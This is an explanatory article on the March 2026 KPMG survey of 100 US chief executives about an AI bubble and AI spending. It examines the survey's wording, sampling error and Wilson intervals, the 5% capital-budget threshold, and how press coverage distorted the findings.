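# The March 2026 KPMG survey of US chief executives on the AI bubble and AI investment

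## How the survey was done and what an AI bubble means

On 10 March 2026 KPMG US, an accounting and consulting firm, published a survey of 100 chief executives of large American companies. The questions covered artificial intelligence (AI), supply chains, mergers, hiring and cybersecurity. News reports singled out two of the AI figures: a quarter of the chief executives believed there was an AI bubble, and 80% planned to keep investing in AI.

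Both figures are shortened from statements in KPMG's press release, *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A* (2026). In the section on AI, KPMG wrote that one in four chief executives "believe there is an AI investment bubble" but have adapted their approach or see no effect on their commitment to AI. In the key findings, it reported "nearly 80% spending at least 5% of their total capital budget on AI". The 80% is therefore the share of companies that met that spending threshold. The technology site TechSpot kept the 5% threshold in its coverage, but Wilkins (2026), in *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble*, dropped it and wrote that 80 percent planned on "pouring money into the tech anyway".

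### The survey and its two relatives

For the 2026 KPMG US CEO Outlook Pulse Survey, or CEO pulse survey for short, KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than a third run companies with more than $10 billion. The survey ran from 26 January to 17 February 2026, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Neither the press release nor the illustrated report on the results, KPMG (2026), gives those dates. The report's two-sentence method note gives the number of respondents and the size of their companies, but not how KPMG found them, how many others declined or which industries they work in. With 100 respondents, each percentage point represents one person, so the sampling error is large.

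KPMG LLP, the firm behind the survey, is the US member of a global network of legally separate firms that together employ more than 276,000 people in 138 countries and territories. It is one of the "Big 4" accounting firms. It audits companies' accounts, handles their taxes and advises them on running their businesses. KPMG has a commercial interest in AI because it also advises companies on the technology.

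KPMG also runs two other surveys that are easy to confuse with this one. The annual CEO Outlook is larger and comes out in the autumn. Hundreds of business leaders answer it anonymously, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *KPMG chief on CEO uncertainty about tariffs, the AI 'hourglass' org shape*. The 2025 edition, KPMG (2025), had 1,350 respondents in eleven countries, 400 of them in the United States, and asked mostly about the next three years. The 2026 edition again included 400 chief executives of large American companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*. Its worldwide sample was 1,400, according to EconoTimes' *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas*.

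The AI Quarterly Pulse covers only AI, and its respondents are senior leaders of many kinds, including chief executives. KPMG published the first round of 2026 as *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) on 31 March, three weeks after the CEO pulse survey. It began collecting answers on 17 February, the day the CEO survey closed. A global edition, new that quarter, gathered 2,110 responses from 20 countries. The second American round, KPMG (2026), followed in the spring.

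| | CEO pulse survey | Annual CEO Outlook | AI Quarterly Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US respondents | 100 chief executives | 400 chief executives in 2025 and in 2026 | 237 senior leaders in the first quarter of 2026, 204 in the second |
| Annual revenue of their companies | over $500 million | over $500 million (2025 edition) | $1 billion or more |
| Fieldwork | 26 January to 17 February 2026 | 5 August to 10 September 2025; 11 August to 21 September 2026 | 17 February to 17 March 2026; 28 April to 25 May 2026 |

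Readers are most likely to confuse the March survey's "nearly 80%" with a result from the annual CEO Outlook, published in October 2026. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) led with the Outlook's finding that "nearly four out of five" chief executives called AI a top investment priority for the next three years. That figure comes from a larger sample and a different question. A company can rank AI among its top priorities and still put less than 5% of its capital budget into it. American and worldwide results also get confused. In March, Axios reported that 35% of "global chief executives" in the previous annual survey were planning job cuts because of AI, while Lichtenberg gives 35% as the earlier figure for the American respondents.

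### Two kinds of bubble

An AI bubble exists when AI share prices or AI spending are higher than later profits will justify. Either can be too high without the other, so it helps to have a name for each case.

A price bubble exists when share prices or company valuations are higher than expected future profits justify. For example, investors might expect a company to earn $1 per share every year, indefinitely, and to pay it all out to shareholders. If they want a return of 5% a year, the share is worth $20, because $1 is 5% of $20. If the share trades at $50, a buyer earns 2% a year, and the price makes sense only if profits rise to $2.50 per share. If there is no good reason to expect that rise, the bubble accounts for $30 of the $50 price.

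An investment bubble exists when a large part of an industry, at the same time, puts more money into building or buying something than its use will repay. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, a building full of computers that it rents out to others, and the rent comes to $7 billion after running costs over the computers' working life. The company has lost $3 billion, before counting any interest. If only one company did this, it would be a bad investment rather than a bubble.

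Either can exist without the other. Suppose the company with the $50 share spent $10 per share on its equipment. If the equipment earns $1 per share a year, a 10% return, it was a good investment even though the share is priced far too high. When the price drops to $20, people who bought at $50 lose $30 a share, but the equipment earns as much as before. The reverse can happen with the data centre. Its owner may have no traded shares, or investors may have expected the $3 billion loss and priced the shares accordingly. The $3 billion is then lost even though nobody overpaid for a share.

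The two often reinforce each other. A high share price makes it cheap for a company to raise money for building, and heavy building can lead investors to expect large profits.

The phrase in KPMG's release, "AI investment bubble", is closer to the second kind. But "investment" can also mean buying shares, and KPMG did not define the term in the release or the report. Wilkins called it an "AI spending bubble", and TechSpot called it just an "AI bubble".

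### AI builders and AI buyers

The meaning of "AI bubble" also depends on whose shares and spending are in question. AI builders are companies that make AI models, chips or data centres, including the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power. AI buyers pay for AI to use in their own business, as a bank does when it buys a system to check documents. Most large companies are buyers. A few, such as Microsoft, are builders that also use AI in their own offices.

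Talk of an AI bubble is mostly about the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, told Fortune (2025) that most of the money people have in mind when they speak of a bubble goes to these companies. He thought the technology was becoming a commodity and that many business uses no longer needed the largest models. If he is right, a builder's valuation could collapse while its customers carried on with cheaper models.

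Most of the 100 chief executives in the CEO pulse survey run companies that buy AI rather than build it. KPMG published no breakdown by industry, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because there are only a handful of big AI builders and many hundreds of American companies with revenue above $500 million. The chief executives' answers also describe what a company does with AI it has bought. When asked where their AI investment was going, 61% named training their workforce, 53% faster innovation, and 52% building AI into operations and everyday work. In another part of the survey, 41% reported using AI to manage compliance with trade rules.

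In the first AI Quarterly Pulse of 2026, American organisations expected to spend an average of $207 million each on AI over the following twelve months. Amazon alone planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. That total is nearly a thousand times the survey average.

Builders and buyers both pay for capital spending from their capital budgets, the money a company sets aside in a year for long-lived assets such as equipment, buildings and software. Wages, rent and electricity are running costs and come from a separate budget, as monthly software subscriptions and staff training usually do. A retailer might have a capital budget of $400 million to cover new shops, delivery vans, warehouse machinery and a stock-control system. For this retailer, the 5% threshold in KPMG's finding would mean spending $20 million a year on AI.

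### Early 2026

The chief executives gave their answers in the middle of a run of startling announcements by the builders. Meta reported its spending plans in the last week of January, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) on 4 February and Amazon a day later, as Angelo (2026), in *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors*, recounts. Together with Microsoft, these companies had forecast about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, by the count in Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Other totals differ a little with the method. The Decoder took the midpoints of the companies' own forecasts, with an analysts' estimate for Microsoft, and arrived at $610 billion, against $360 billion in 2025:

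| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 92 | 180 |
| Meta | 71 | 125 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 105 |

People spoke of a bubble because income was not keeping up with spending. Varghese and Rooprai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Big Tech's quarter in four charts*, that returns had so far lagged the growth in spending while share valuations were high. The worries about spending and share prices need separate names because the two can move in opposite directions. After the four companies reported their results, they lost a combined $950 billion in market value, by The Decoder's figures, while their planned spending rose.

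Investors also worried about who the customers were. Microsoft disclosed that a single company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held 45% of its $625 billion in future cloud contracts, according to Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety*. Much of Microsoft's expected income therefore depended on whether another AI builder could pay. Alphabet, however, said on its earnings call that it had been "supply constrained" even while it added capacity. Demand beyond what Alphabet could supply suggests that it was not overbuilding, though demand in 2026 does not prove that customers will earn enough from AI to keep paying.

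Respondents were much more confident about their own businesses than about the economy. Over the coming year, 83% were confident in the growth of their own company and 86% in that of their industry, but only 55% were confident in the growth of the US economy and 53% in that of the world economy. On the US economy, 32% were neutral and 13% lacked confidence, while on their own company, 17% were neutral and none lacked confidence.

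The two answers are compatible because large companies can grow in a slow economy, though some of the gap may reflect executives' high opinion of their own firms. Their answers about investment, given well before they were asked about AI, show a similar split between their view of the market and their decisions for their own companies. While 52% saw enough certainty in the market to make significant investment decisions, 28% did not but were going ahead anyway, and the remaining 20% felt the uncertainty was affecting their ability to decide.

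The annual CEO Outlook of 2025 asked American chief executives about their country's growth over the next three years, and 86% were confident. The CEO pulse survey asked only about the next year, so its figure of 55% does not show that confidence had collapsed.

KPMG stopped collecting answers eleven days before the war with Iran began, with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, then almost stopped, and on 2 March Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, settled near $78 a barrel, according to Bloomberg's *Crude Oil Spikes as Mideast War All But Halts Hormuz Ship Strait* (2026). By the day KPMG published, the price had passed $100 for the first time since 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Oil swings $30 in a day* (2026). Brent had already risen from $60.75 at the start of the year to $72.48 on the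 eve of the war, according to Rubio's *How the US-Iran war took oil prices on a wild ride*.

The economy had therefore changed by the time readers saw the chief executives' answers in March. Chief Executive's *CEO Optimism Cools In March Survey As Economic Concerns Rise*, a separate poll of 237 American chief executives on 3 and 4 March, found that 41% planned to increase capital spending, down from 50% in February. Among those who expected conditions to worsen, a quarter cited the war as a reason, and more cited inflation, a slowdown or domestic politics.

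Chief executives' confidence kept falling into the spring. The Conference Board, a business research group, measures it with an index in which a reading above 50 means that positive answers outnumber negative ones. Nordqvist (2026) reported in August, in *CEO confidence turns positive as pessimism recedes, but investment remains cautious*, that the index fell from 59 in the first quarter of 2026 to 47 in the second, then recovered to 52 in the third.

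## What the one-in-four answer on the bubble shows

KPMG reported the bubble finding in one sentence, the last of the AI results in its press release. The finding covers only chief executives who believe there is an AI bubble and who "have adapted their approach or don't see it affecting their commitment to AI".

The quarter therefore consists of chief executives who believe there is a bubble and have reacted to it in one of two ways. A chief executive who saw a bubble and was cutting back on AI because of it may fit neither description. If KPMG left such people out, more than 25% of the 100 saw a bubble.

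Press coverage, including TechSpot's and Wilkins's, left out the two reactions. Wilkins saw a contradiction between believing in a bubble and spending on AI anyway, but some of that contradiction may come from the way KPMG counted. If the quarter excludes everyone the bubble had deterred from AI, it cannot show how often a bubble deters people.

Even among the quarter of chief executives who gave this answer, AI spending may have fallen. "Adapted their approach" could describe a bank that replaces a five-year contract with one AI supplier with a monthly one, so that it can leave if the supplier gets into trouble, or a manufacturer that cuts its AI budget from $40 million to $25 million and keeps only the projects that pay back within a year. KPMG did not publish how many of the 25 had adapted and how many saw no effect, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of them may have changed course.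 It also did not publish how many of them were among the companies spending at least 5% of their capital budget on AI.

### The missing question

The exact wording of KPMG's question about the bubble is unknown, as are the other answers respondents could choose. The press release ends with nine tables showing survey questions and the share of chief executives who gave each answer. They cover growth prospects, deals, market certainty, hiring, leadership development and returns on AI, but not the bubble. A question-and-answer summary also omits it, and the illustrated report only repeats the press release's sentence about it. KPMG did not single out the bubble, since it also printed no tables for several other findings, including those on capital budgets and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

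Any reconstruction of the bubble question is a guess, but KPMG may have built it like the survey's question about market certainty. The three possible answers to that question combined a view of the market with the effect on the chief executive's investment decisions. The bubble question may likewise have offered one statement for people who saw no bubble and several for people who did, depending on how they had reacted. The published sentence would then combine people who had adapted with people who saw no effect.

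The certainty question also gives an idea of how much such a sentence can leave out. If KPMG had published only that 28% of chief executives felt there was too little certainty but were not letting it hold them back, readers would have taken 28% as the share who doubted the market. Another 20% doubted it and felt the uncertainty was affecting their decisions, so the full share was 48%.

It is also possible that KPMG first asked everyone whether there was a bubble, and then asked those who agreed what they had done about it. In that case the 25 could be everyone who saw a bubble, with none of them simply cutting back. The certainty question is weak evidence that KPMG asked in one step instead.

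The table below contains two sets of invented answers from 100 chief executives. KPMG could have summarised either set with the sentence it published.

| Invented answer | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| There is no bubble | 75 | 35 |
| There is a bubble, and we are cutting back on AI | 0 | 20 |
| There is a bubble, and we have adapted our approach | 5 | 15 |
| There is a bubble, but it does not affect our commitment | 20 | 10 |
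| Not sure | 0 | 20 |
| Total who see a bubble | 25 | 45 |

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) advises survey researchers to ask about one concept at a time, which helps to prevent this kind of confusion. Whether there is a bubble is one concept, and what a company has done about it is another. Accenture, a consulting firm, found that 52% of executives would keep investing in AI even if a bubble burst, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders keep betting on AI even amid bubble fears* (2026). That result covers only the reaction, because an executive can give that answer without believing that there is a bubble.

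### The other three quarters

The other 75% of chief executives may include some who saw a bubble and were cutting back and some who were undecided, so 75% is not the share who denied that there was a bubble. When KPMG asked about the growth of the US economy, it offered a neutral answer, and 32% chose it. The certainty question had no neutral answer. If the bubble question had none either, undecided chief executives had to choose a statement that did not fit or skip the question.

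Some of the 75 may also have taken the phrase "AI investment bubble" literally. A chief executive might think AI shares are far too expensive but expect the new data centres to earn back what they cost. That executive would see a bubble in share prices but not in investment, and could reasonably have answered no. Many executives may hold this view. In a later survey, 83% of chief financial officers called US stocks overvalued (Estrada, 2026, *83% of CFOs say U.S. stocks are overvalued*), though that figure covers all US shares, not only those of AI companies.

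Among the 100 respondents, then, a quarter is closer to a minimum than to a total. At least 25 accepted a statement that there was a bubble, and we don't know how many would have accepted it without the words about adapting or staying committed. The 25 could also be too high if the belief and the reaction came in a single statement, because some chief executives may have chosen it to express their commitment to AI without thinking hard about the bubble.

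### Sampling error

With only 100 respondents, chance could have moved the result by several percentage points. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in 95% of repeated random samples. The true share is the proportion of all chief executives of large American companies who would have given the same answer.

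The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, gives an interval containing every true share that could plausibly have produced the result. If the true share were 20%, random samples of 100 would have a standard error, the typical distance between a sample and the truth, of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of samples would fall within 1.96 standard errors of 20%, which is between 12% and 28%. KPMG's 25% lies inside that range, so 20% belongs in the interval. If the true share were 15%, the range would be 8% to 22%. KPMG's 25% lies outside it, so 15% does not belong in the interval.

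The formula finds both ends of the interval without trying each value. In it, p is the share in the sample, n is the number of respondents and z is 1.96:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For 25 chief executives out of 100, p is 0.25 and z² is 3.84. The steps are:

1. The divisor, 1 + z²/n, is 1 + 0.0384 = 1.0384.
2. The centre is (0.25 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.2592.
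3. Under the square root, 0.25 × 0.75 / 100 = 0.001875, and z²/4n² adds 0.000096. The total is 0.001971, and its square root is 0.0444.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0444 / 1.0384 = 0.0838.
5. The interval runs from 0.2592 − 0.0838 to 0.2592 + 0.0838, or from 17.5% to 34.3%.

Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about one in six to about one in three. "One in four" may also be rounded, and if the count was 24 or 26, both ends of that range would shift by about a percentage point.

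KPMG's "nearly 80%" is 79%. With p at 0.79, the centre of the interval is (0.79 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.7793. The term under the square root is 0.79 × 0.21 / 100 + 0.000096 = 0.001755, and its square root is 0.0419. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0419 / 1.0384 = 0.0791, so the interval runs from 70.0% to 85.8%. It is almost as wide as the interval for the bubble, but the width matters less here because even 70% is a large majority.

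Sampling error also limits comparisons over time. If KPMG put the bubble question to another 100 chief executives and 35% gave the same answer, the ten-point rise could easily be due to chance. With two random samples of this size, the gap would need to be about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A breakdown of the 25 chief executives who gave this answer would be even less precise. If KPMG had reported that 15 of them had adapted their approach, the Wilson interval for that 60% would run from about 41% to 77%.

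### How KPMG found its respondents

All these calculations assume that KPMG chose companies at random. AAPOR contrasts random samples with nonprobability samples, which include volunteers on online panels and people recruited through personal networks. KPMG has not disclosed which kind it used, even on the survey's web page.

The Wilson interval is still useful. AAPOR (2016) lists the random-sample formula among four common ways to estimate precision when the sample is not random. But the estimate then depends on the 100 chief executives resembling a random draw, and nobody outside KPMG can check that. AAPOR expects all survey researchers, members or not, to follow its principles (*Code of Ethics*, 2026). In its disclosure template, it asks them for the dates of data collection and, for random samples, an estimate of sampling error. KPMG's release and report contain neither.

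KPMG also did not report how many chief executives declined to take part, which could matter more than sampling error. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it approached 400 and 300 declined. If 40% of those 300 would have given the bubble answer, which is not an extreme assumption, that adds 120 people to the 25 who did give it. The total is 145 out of 400, or 36%, which is above the top of the Wilson interval. The Wilson formula does not account for this kind of error. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) object to the usual margin of error in election polling because it covers only sampling error. They recommend that pollsters publish a total margin of error that includes every other kind of error too.

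The number of KPMG clients among the 100 is also unknown. In 2025 Lichtenberg wrote that leaders "answer the call" from KPMG for the annual CEO Outlook, which suggests that the firm contacts them itself, but KPMG may have run the smaller survey differently. Clients who have already bought AI advice are probably more committed to AI than other chief executives. Including them could lower the share who see a bubble, but it could also raise the share who see one and carry on with AI, which is the group in KPMG's sentence, so the direction of any error is hard to guess.

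The mix of listed and private companies matters too. KPMG's *Private company CEO Outlook* (2026), which uses the American answers from the 2025 annual survey, compares 305 listed companies with 95 private ones. Among chief executives of the listed companies, 76% called AI their top investment priority, compared with 67% at the private ones. The gap was wider on timing, with 26% at listed companies and 5% at private ones expecting a return on AI within a year. KPMG has not published the split for the March survey, but more than a third of its respondents led companies with revenue above $10 billion, compared with 22% in the annual survey.

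In October 2026, Lichtenberg asked Tim Walsh, KPMG's US chair and chief executive, how the firm's annual survey could show both more planned job cuts and more hiring for AI skills. Walsh answered, "You've got to discount the percentages", but agreed with the direction of the results. It makes sense to treat the March figures the same way. A substantial minority of the chief executives saw an AI bubble and had not given up on AI, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

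### KPMG's interest in the answer

KPMG sells AI advice, so it gains when chief executives regard AI spending as necessary. Its surveys also work as advertising. KPMG's *Executive Insights*, a web page with results from the AI Quarterly Pulse for the third quarter of 2026, invites readers to learn how the firm can "help you realize the full potential of GenAI" (generative AI). KPMG also stands to gain from spending on cybersecurity. In the March survey, 67% of chief executives were increasing their investment in it, and Walsh told Lichtenberg in October that the security risks in companies' old computer systems were "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for KPMG.

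Still, KPMG published results that an advertisement would leave out. In the March survey, 16% of chief executives said returns on their generative AI were below expectations, and 67% had not yet redefined jobs or career paths for AI. Walsh conceded in the release that "AI-driven value is lagging", and he told Axios that most companies were not getting a return on their AI and could not see one coming. A few weeks later, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) described companies' performance with AI as "uneven" even though adoption was spreading.

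These results are some evidence of KPMG's honesty, but weaker evidence than they might seem. A consulting firm benefits when its clients are committed to AI and having trouble with it. Walsh's remedy for the lag was "embedding its use into new business models and ways of working", which is the sort of work companies hire consultants to do. KPMG published no figure for chief executives who see a bubble and are cutting back on AI, which is the answer that would hurt its business. Perhaps nobody gave that answer, or perhaps the survey did not offer it. KPMG did report that uncertainty had hurt the investment decisions of 20% of chief executives, so it does not hide every discouraging result. There is no sign that it invented or altered any numbers, but its commercial interest is a reason to look closely at which answers it added together and which it published.

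Walsh also gave a reason why talk of a bubble had not put chief executives off investing in AI. Walsh said in the release that they might worry a bit about the economy or a "so-called AI bubble", but "they don't view AI investments as discretionary ...". A company can postpone discretionary spending, such as on a new headquarters, without much harm. If AI spending is required, a company still has to buy AI even though it may pay too much in a bubble.

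In the introduction to the illustrated report, Walsh repeats the point as a plain description of how chief executives think. But none of the published results comes from a question about whether AI spending is optional. The remark may draw on answers that KPMG did not publish, or on Walsh's conversations with clients. The closest published evidence is the share of capital budgets going to AI, but a company could put 5% of its budget into AI whether its chief executive considers the spending a necessity or a gamble.

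## What the 80 percent figure on investment shows

The 80% figure comes from a question that asked chief executives what share of their organisation's 2026 capital budget would go to AI initiatives. The title of KPMG's press release, *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A Amidst Subdued Confidence* (2026), gives the impression that KPMG asked them whether they would go on investing in AI, but KPMG published no such question.

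The question covered only one year of spending, so the answers can't show whether companies are still as committed to AI as before. A company with a capital budget of $300 million that cut its AI spending from $45 million in 2025 to $15 million in 2026 would be at 5% and count towards the 80%. If it had instead raised its AI spending from $2 million to $14 million, it would be just under 5% and wouldn't count.

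### The published bands

KPMG reported that 37 of the 100 chief executives were putting 5–10% of the capital budget into AI, 35 were putting in 11–20%, and six were putting in 21–30%. These three bands add up to 78%, but the survey's web page gives the share at 5% or more as 79%. Similarly, the press release says 41% were spending at least 10%, which is the sum of the two upper bands, while the web page says 42%.

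One chief executive whose company was putting more than 30% of its capital budget into AI would explain both differences. KPMG published no band above 30%, so the published bands would leave out this person and add up to 78 and 41, while all the answers would add up to 79 and 42.

This is an inference, but rounding is an unlikely explanation. If all 100 chief executives answered a question, each percentage is already a whole number and needs no rounding. Consistent with this, the answers to each question add up to exactly 100% in seven of the nine tables at the end of the press release. In the other two, on how companies would fill gaps in cybersecurity and AI talent, they add up to 99%. KPMG seems to have put those two questions only to the chief executives who were worried about the gap, 36 for cybersecurity and 61 for AI. This would explain every percentage in the two tables, since each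 matches a whole number of people out of 36 or 61, respectively, after rounding.

The table below adds the two missing groups to the published bands. The last column applies each band to the company with the $300 million budget.

| Share of 2026 capital budget going to AI | Chief executives out of 100 | Amount on a $300 million capital budget |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5%, or not known | 21 (inferred) | less than $15 million |
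| 5–10% | 37 | $15–30 million |
| 11–20% | 35 | $33–60 million |
| 21–30% | 6 | $63–90 million |
| More than 30% | 1 (inferred) | more than $90 million |

If the 21 in the first row were all below 5%, the company in the middle of the ranking was in the 5–10% band.

KPMG's phrase "at least 10%" is slightly inaccurate. A company putting exactly 10% into AI belongs in the 5–10% band, so the 41 or 42 companies are those above 10%. Ten per cent is also a round number that a chief executive would give as an estimate, so the true share at 10% or more could be well above 42%.

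### The remaining fifth

KPMG published nothing about the other 21 chief executives. The question may have had separate options for "less than 5%", "nothing" and "don't know".

Any of the 21 could be investing in AI. A company that puts 4% of a $300 million capital budget into AI is spending $12 million. An insurer might use its operating budget to pay for all its AI, including monthly subscriptions and consultants to set it up. Its chief executive could truthfully answer that none of the capital budget went to AI, even if the insurer spent more on AI than some companies in the top band.

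At least 79 of the companies in the survey therefore invest in AI, and the answers are compatible with all 100 investing. The shortened claim that 80% "plan to keep investing" may understate how many companies invest, and it presents a single year's budget as a commitment to continue.

### What 5% of a capital budget amounts to

A company with $5 billion in revenue might have a capital budget of $300 million. It would reach the 5% threshold by spending $15 million on AI, which is 0.3% of its revenue. A company at the bottom of KPMG's range, with revenue of $500 million and a capital budget in the same proportion, would reach it by spending $1.5 million.

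The threshold in dollars also varies widely between industries. An electricity company with $5 billion in revenue might have a capital budget of $2 billion, because it builds power plants and lines, and would need to spend $100 million on AI to reach 5%. An advertising group with the same revenue might have a capital budget of $50 million, mostly for offices and computers, and would need to spend only $2.5 million. Without the respondents' industries or any dollar amounts, the percentages can't be converted into dollars.

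KPMG also did not publish a definition of "AI initiatives". A retailer with a capital budget of $300 million might spend $20 million on warehouse machinery that uses AI to recognise packages. If its chief executive counts the whole purchase as AI, the share is about 7%, which passes the threshold. Counting only the $3 million of recognition software gives 1%. Both answers are defensible, and a chief executive who wants the company to look modern has a reason to prefer the larger one.

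The uses that chief executives named for the money also raise doubt about whether all of it is capital spending. The most common was training the workforce, at 61%, ahead of faster innovation and building AI into operations. Companies usually pay for training out of running costs, even when staff are learning to use software bought from the capital budget. The three shares add up to 166%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one use, and the percentages do not show how much money went to each.

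There are two ways to reconcile training with a question about capital budgets. KPMG may have asked about the uses of all AI spending, in which case the two answers cover different amounts. Or some chief executives may have included all their AI spending when they answered the budget question too. Suppose the company with the $300 million capital budget spends $9 million on building AI software and $8 million on training and subscriptions. Strictly, only the $9 million counts, so the share is 3%, which is below the threshold. A chief executive who compares the whole $17 million with the capital budget gets 5.7%, which is above it.

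### How the claim changed in the press

The idea that investment was continuing came from KPMG, whose key findings introduce the figure with the words "AI investment continues", followed by the 5% threshold. The first reports kept the threshold. Business Insider reported that nearly 80% of chief executives were allocating "at least 5% of their capital budgets to AI this year", in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Despite concerns of a bubble, CEOs say they are spending big*. But that headline describes 5% as "spending big", and the word "despite" connects the spending to the bubble.

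TechSpot, which got the survey results from Business Insider, also kept the threshold but added a motive. It wrote that most chief executives thought it "more important to be seen spending big" than to be cautious, but KPMG published no question about how they wanted to be seen. TechSpot also misreported a figure on jobs. KPMG found that 9% of all the chief executives expected job cuts because of AI. TechSpot wrote that 9% of the one in five who expected any cuts did, which would be about two people instead of nine.

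The title of Yahoo Finance's *Nearly 80% Of CEOs Are Pouring Billions Into AI This Year* (18 March 2026) is a poor description of what a typical company was spending, although the article correctly gives the 79% figure and the 5% threshold. A company at the threshold would need a capital budget of $20 billion to spend $1 billion on AI. If all 79 companies resembled the one with $5 billion in revenue and spent exactly 5%, they would spend about $1.2 billion in total. The group as a whole may well have been spending billions, since many companies were above the threshold and some were much larger.

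Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, left out the threshold and presented the 80% as the share of chief executives who planned to spend on AI "anyway". The article then cites a survey by Boston Consulting Group, another consulting firm, in which 94% of chief executives said they would continue investing in AI at similar or higher levels even if it did not pay off. Because both results appear in one short article, a reader could easily but mistakenly assume that KPMG had also asked about continuing to invest.

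Axios focused its report on hiring and job cuts and left out the 80 percent figure, the bubble and the capital budgets.

### How many saw a bubble and spent at least 5%

The word "anyway" connects two results that KPMG published separately. Both percentages could be correct even if there were very little overlap between the chief executives who gave the bubble answer and those who passed the 5% threshold.

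Only 21 of the 100 were outside the group at 5% or more. All 21 could have been among the 25 who gave the bubble answer, and then just four people would be in both groups. In general, the smallest possible overlap between two groups is the sum of their shares minus 100%, or zero if the result is negative:

```
smallest overlap = 25% + 79% − 100% = 4%
```

The largest possible overlap is 25%, if everyone who gave the bubble answer also passed the threshold. Both extremes fit the published figures:

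| Chief executives out of 100 | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the bubble answer, 5% or more on AI | 4 | 25 |
| Gave the bubble answer, less than 5% or not known | 21 | 0 |
| Did not give the bubble answer, 5% or more on AI | 75 | 54 |
| Did not give the bubble answer, less than 5% or not known | 0 | 21 |

If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 20, because 79% of 25 is 19.75. An overlap of four would mean that chief executives who saw a bubble were far less likely than the others to pass the threshold, which seems unlikely but is possible given the percentages. The minimum overlap of 4% may not hold for large American companies in general. Allowing for sampling error, the true shares could be as low as about 18% and 70%, and two groups of that size need not overlap.

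The claim that chief executives see a bubble but keep investing therefore depends on the wording of the bubble answer, which covers people who had adapted their approach or saw no effect on their commitment to AI. The 79% figure adds almost no support for it. A chief executive who had cut AI spending to 2% of the capital budget could still have "adapted" and be counted in the quarter.

The table also affects how to read the word "despite" in the headlines. Even with the largest possible overlap, 54 of the 79 chief executives at 5% or more, the group behind the 80% figure, had not given the bubble answer. Some of them may still have seen a bubble.

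### The other 79%

KPMG published another 79% figure about AI investment in the same month. In its first-quarter *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 79% of the 237 American business leaders surveyed expected AI to remain a top investment priority even if a recession came within twelve months. This is closer to "plan to keep investing" than anything KPMG published from the CEO pulse survey. The quarterly survey came out on 31 March, too late to influence the first press reports, but anyone searching for the figure later could easily attach one survey's wording to the other's figure.

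The two results measure different things. A recession is a fall in activity across the whole economy, which can happen without an AI bubble bursting, and a company can keep AI as its top priority while spending less on it. For example, if a recession leads a company to cut its capital budget from $300 million to $200 million and its AI spending by a fifth, from $50 million to $40 million, AI's share of the budget rises from 17% to 20%, and AI may well still be the top priority.

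In an earlier round, published on 15 January in KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) with results from the last quarter of 2025, 67% of business leaders said they would maintain AI spending if a recession came. That is a stronger commitment than keeping AI among the top priorities, so the difference between 67% and 79% may come from the wording and not from greater determination among leaders.

The answers also vary by industry. In separate first-quarter KPMG samples of 100 leaders each, 96% in technology, 94% in banking and 94% in asset management and private equity said they would keep AI as a top priority in a recession. All three figures are far above the 79% in the main sample, which suggests that leaders in other industries were less likely to say this. The mix of industries in the CEO pulse survey could also have affected its results.

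In the same quarterly survey, organisations planned to spend an average of $207 million on AI over the next twelve months, up from $114 million a year earlier and $124 million in the previous quarter. For the company with $5 billion in revenue, $207 million would be more than two-thirds of its capital budget. But the average includes AI spending that isn't capital spending, and more than a third of the organisations surveyed had revenue of $10 billion or more.

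A few very large spenders can also pull up an average. If four companies plan to spend $40 million each and a fifth plans to spend $875 million, the average is $207 million, though none of them plans to spend close to that. KPMG did not publish the median, the amount that half the organisations exceed, so the typical company could be planning to spend far less than the average. A few big spenders joining the sample could also explain part of the two-thirds rise in a single quarter.

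### The budget question in the 2025 CEO Outlook

Chief executives gave higher figures in KPMG's annual survey the previous autumn than in March 2026. For that survey, the 2025 CEO Outlook, KPMG asked 400 American chief executives what percentage of their budget they expected to spend on AI over the next twelve months. Of these, 19% expected to spend less than 10%, 69% expected 10–20%, 10% expected 20–30%, and 2% expected 30–40%. In the worldwide edition, 69% of chief executives also expected to spend 10–20% (KPMG, 2025).

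In the autumn, 81% of the American chief executives answered 10% or more, but in February only 42% did. A gap of 39 points is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. However, the two questions differ too much to show that companies sharply reduced AI's share of their budgets within six months.

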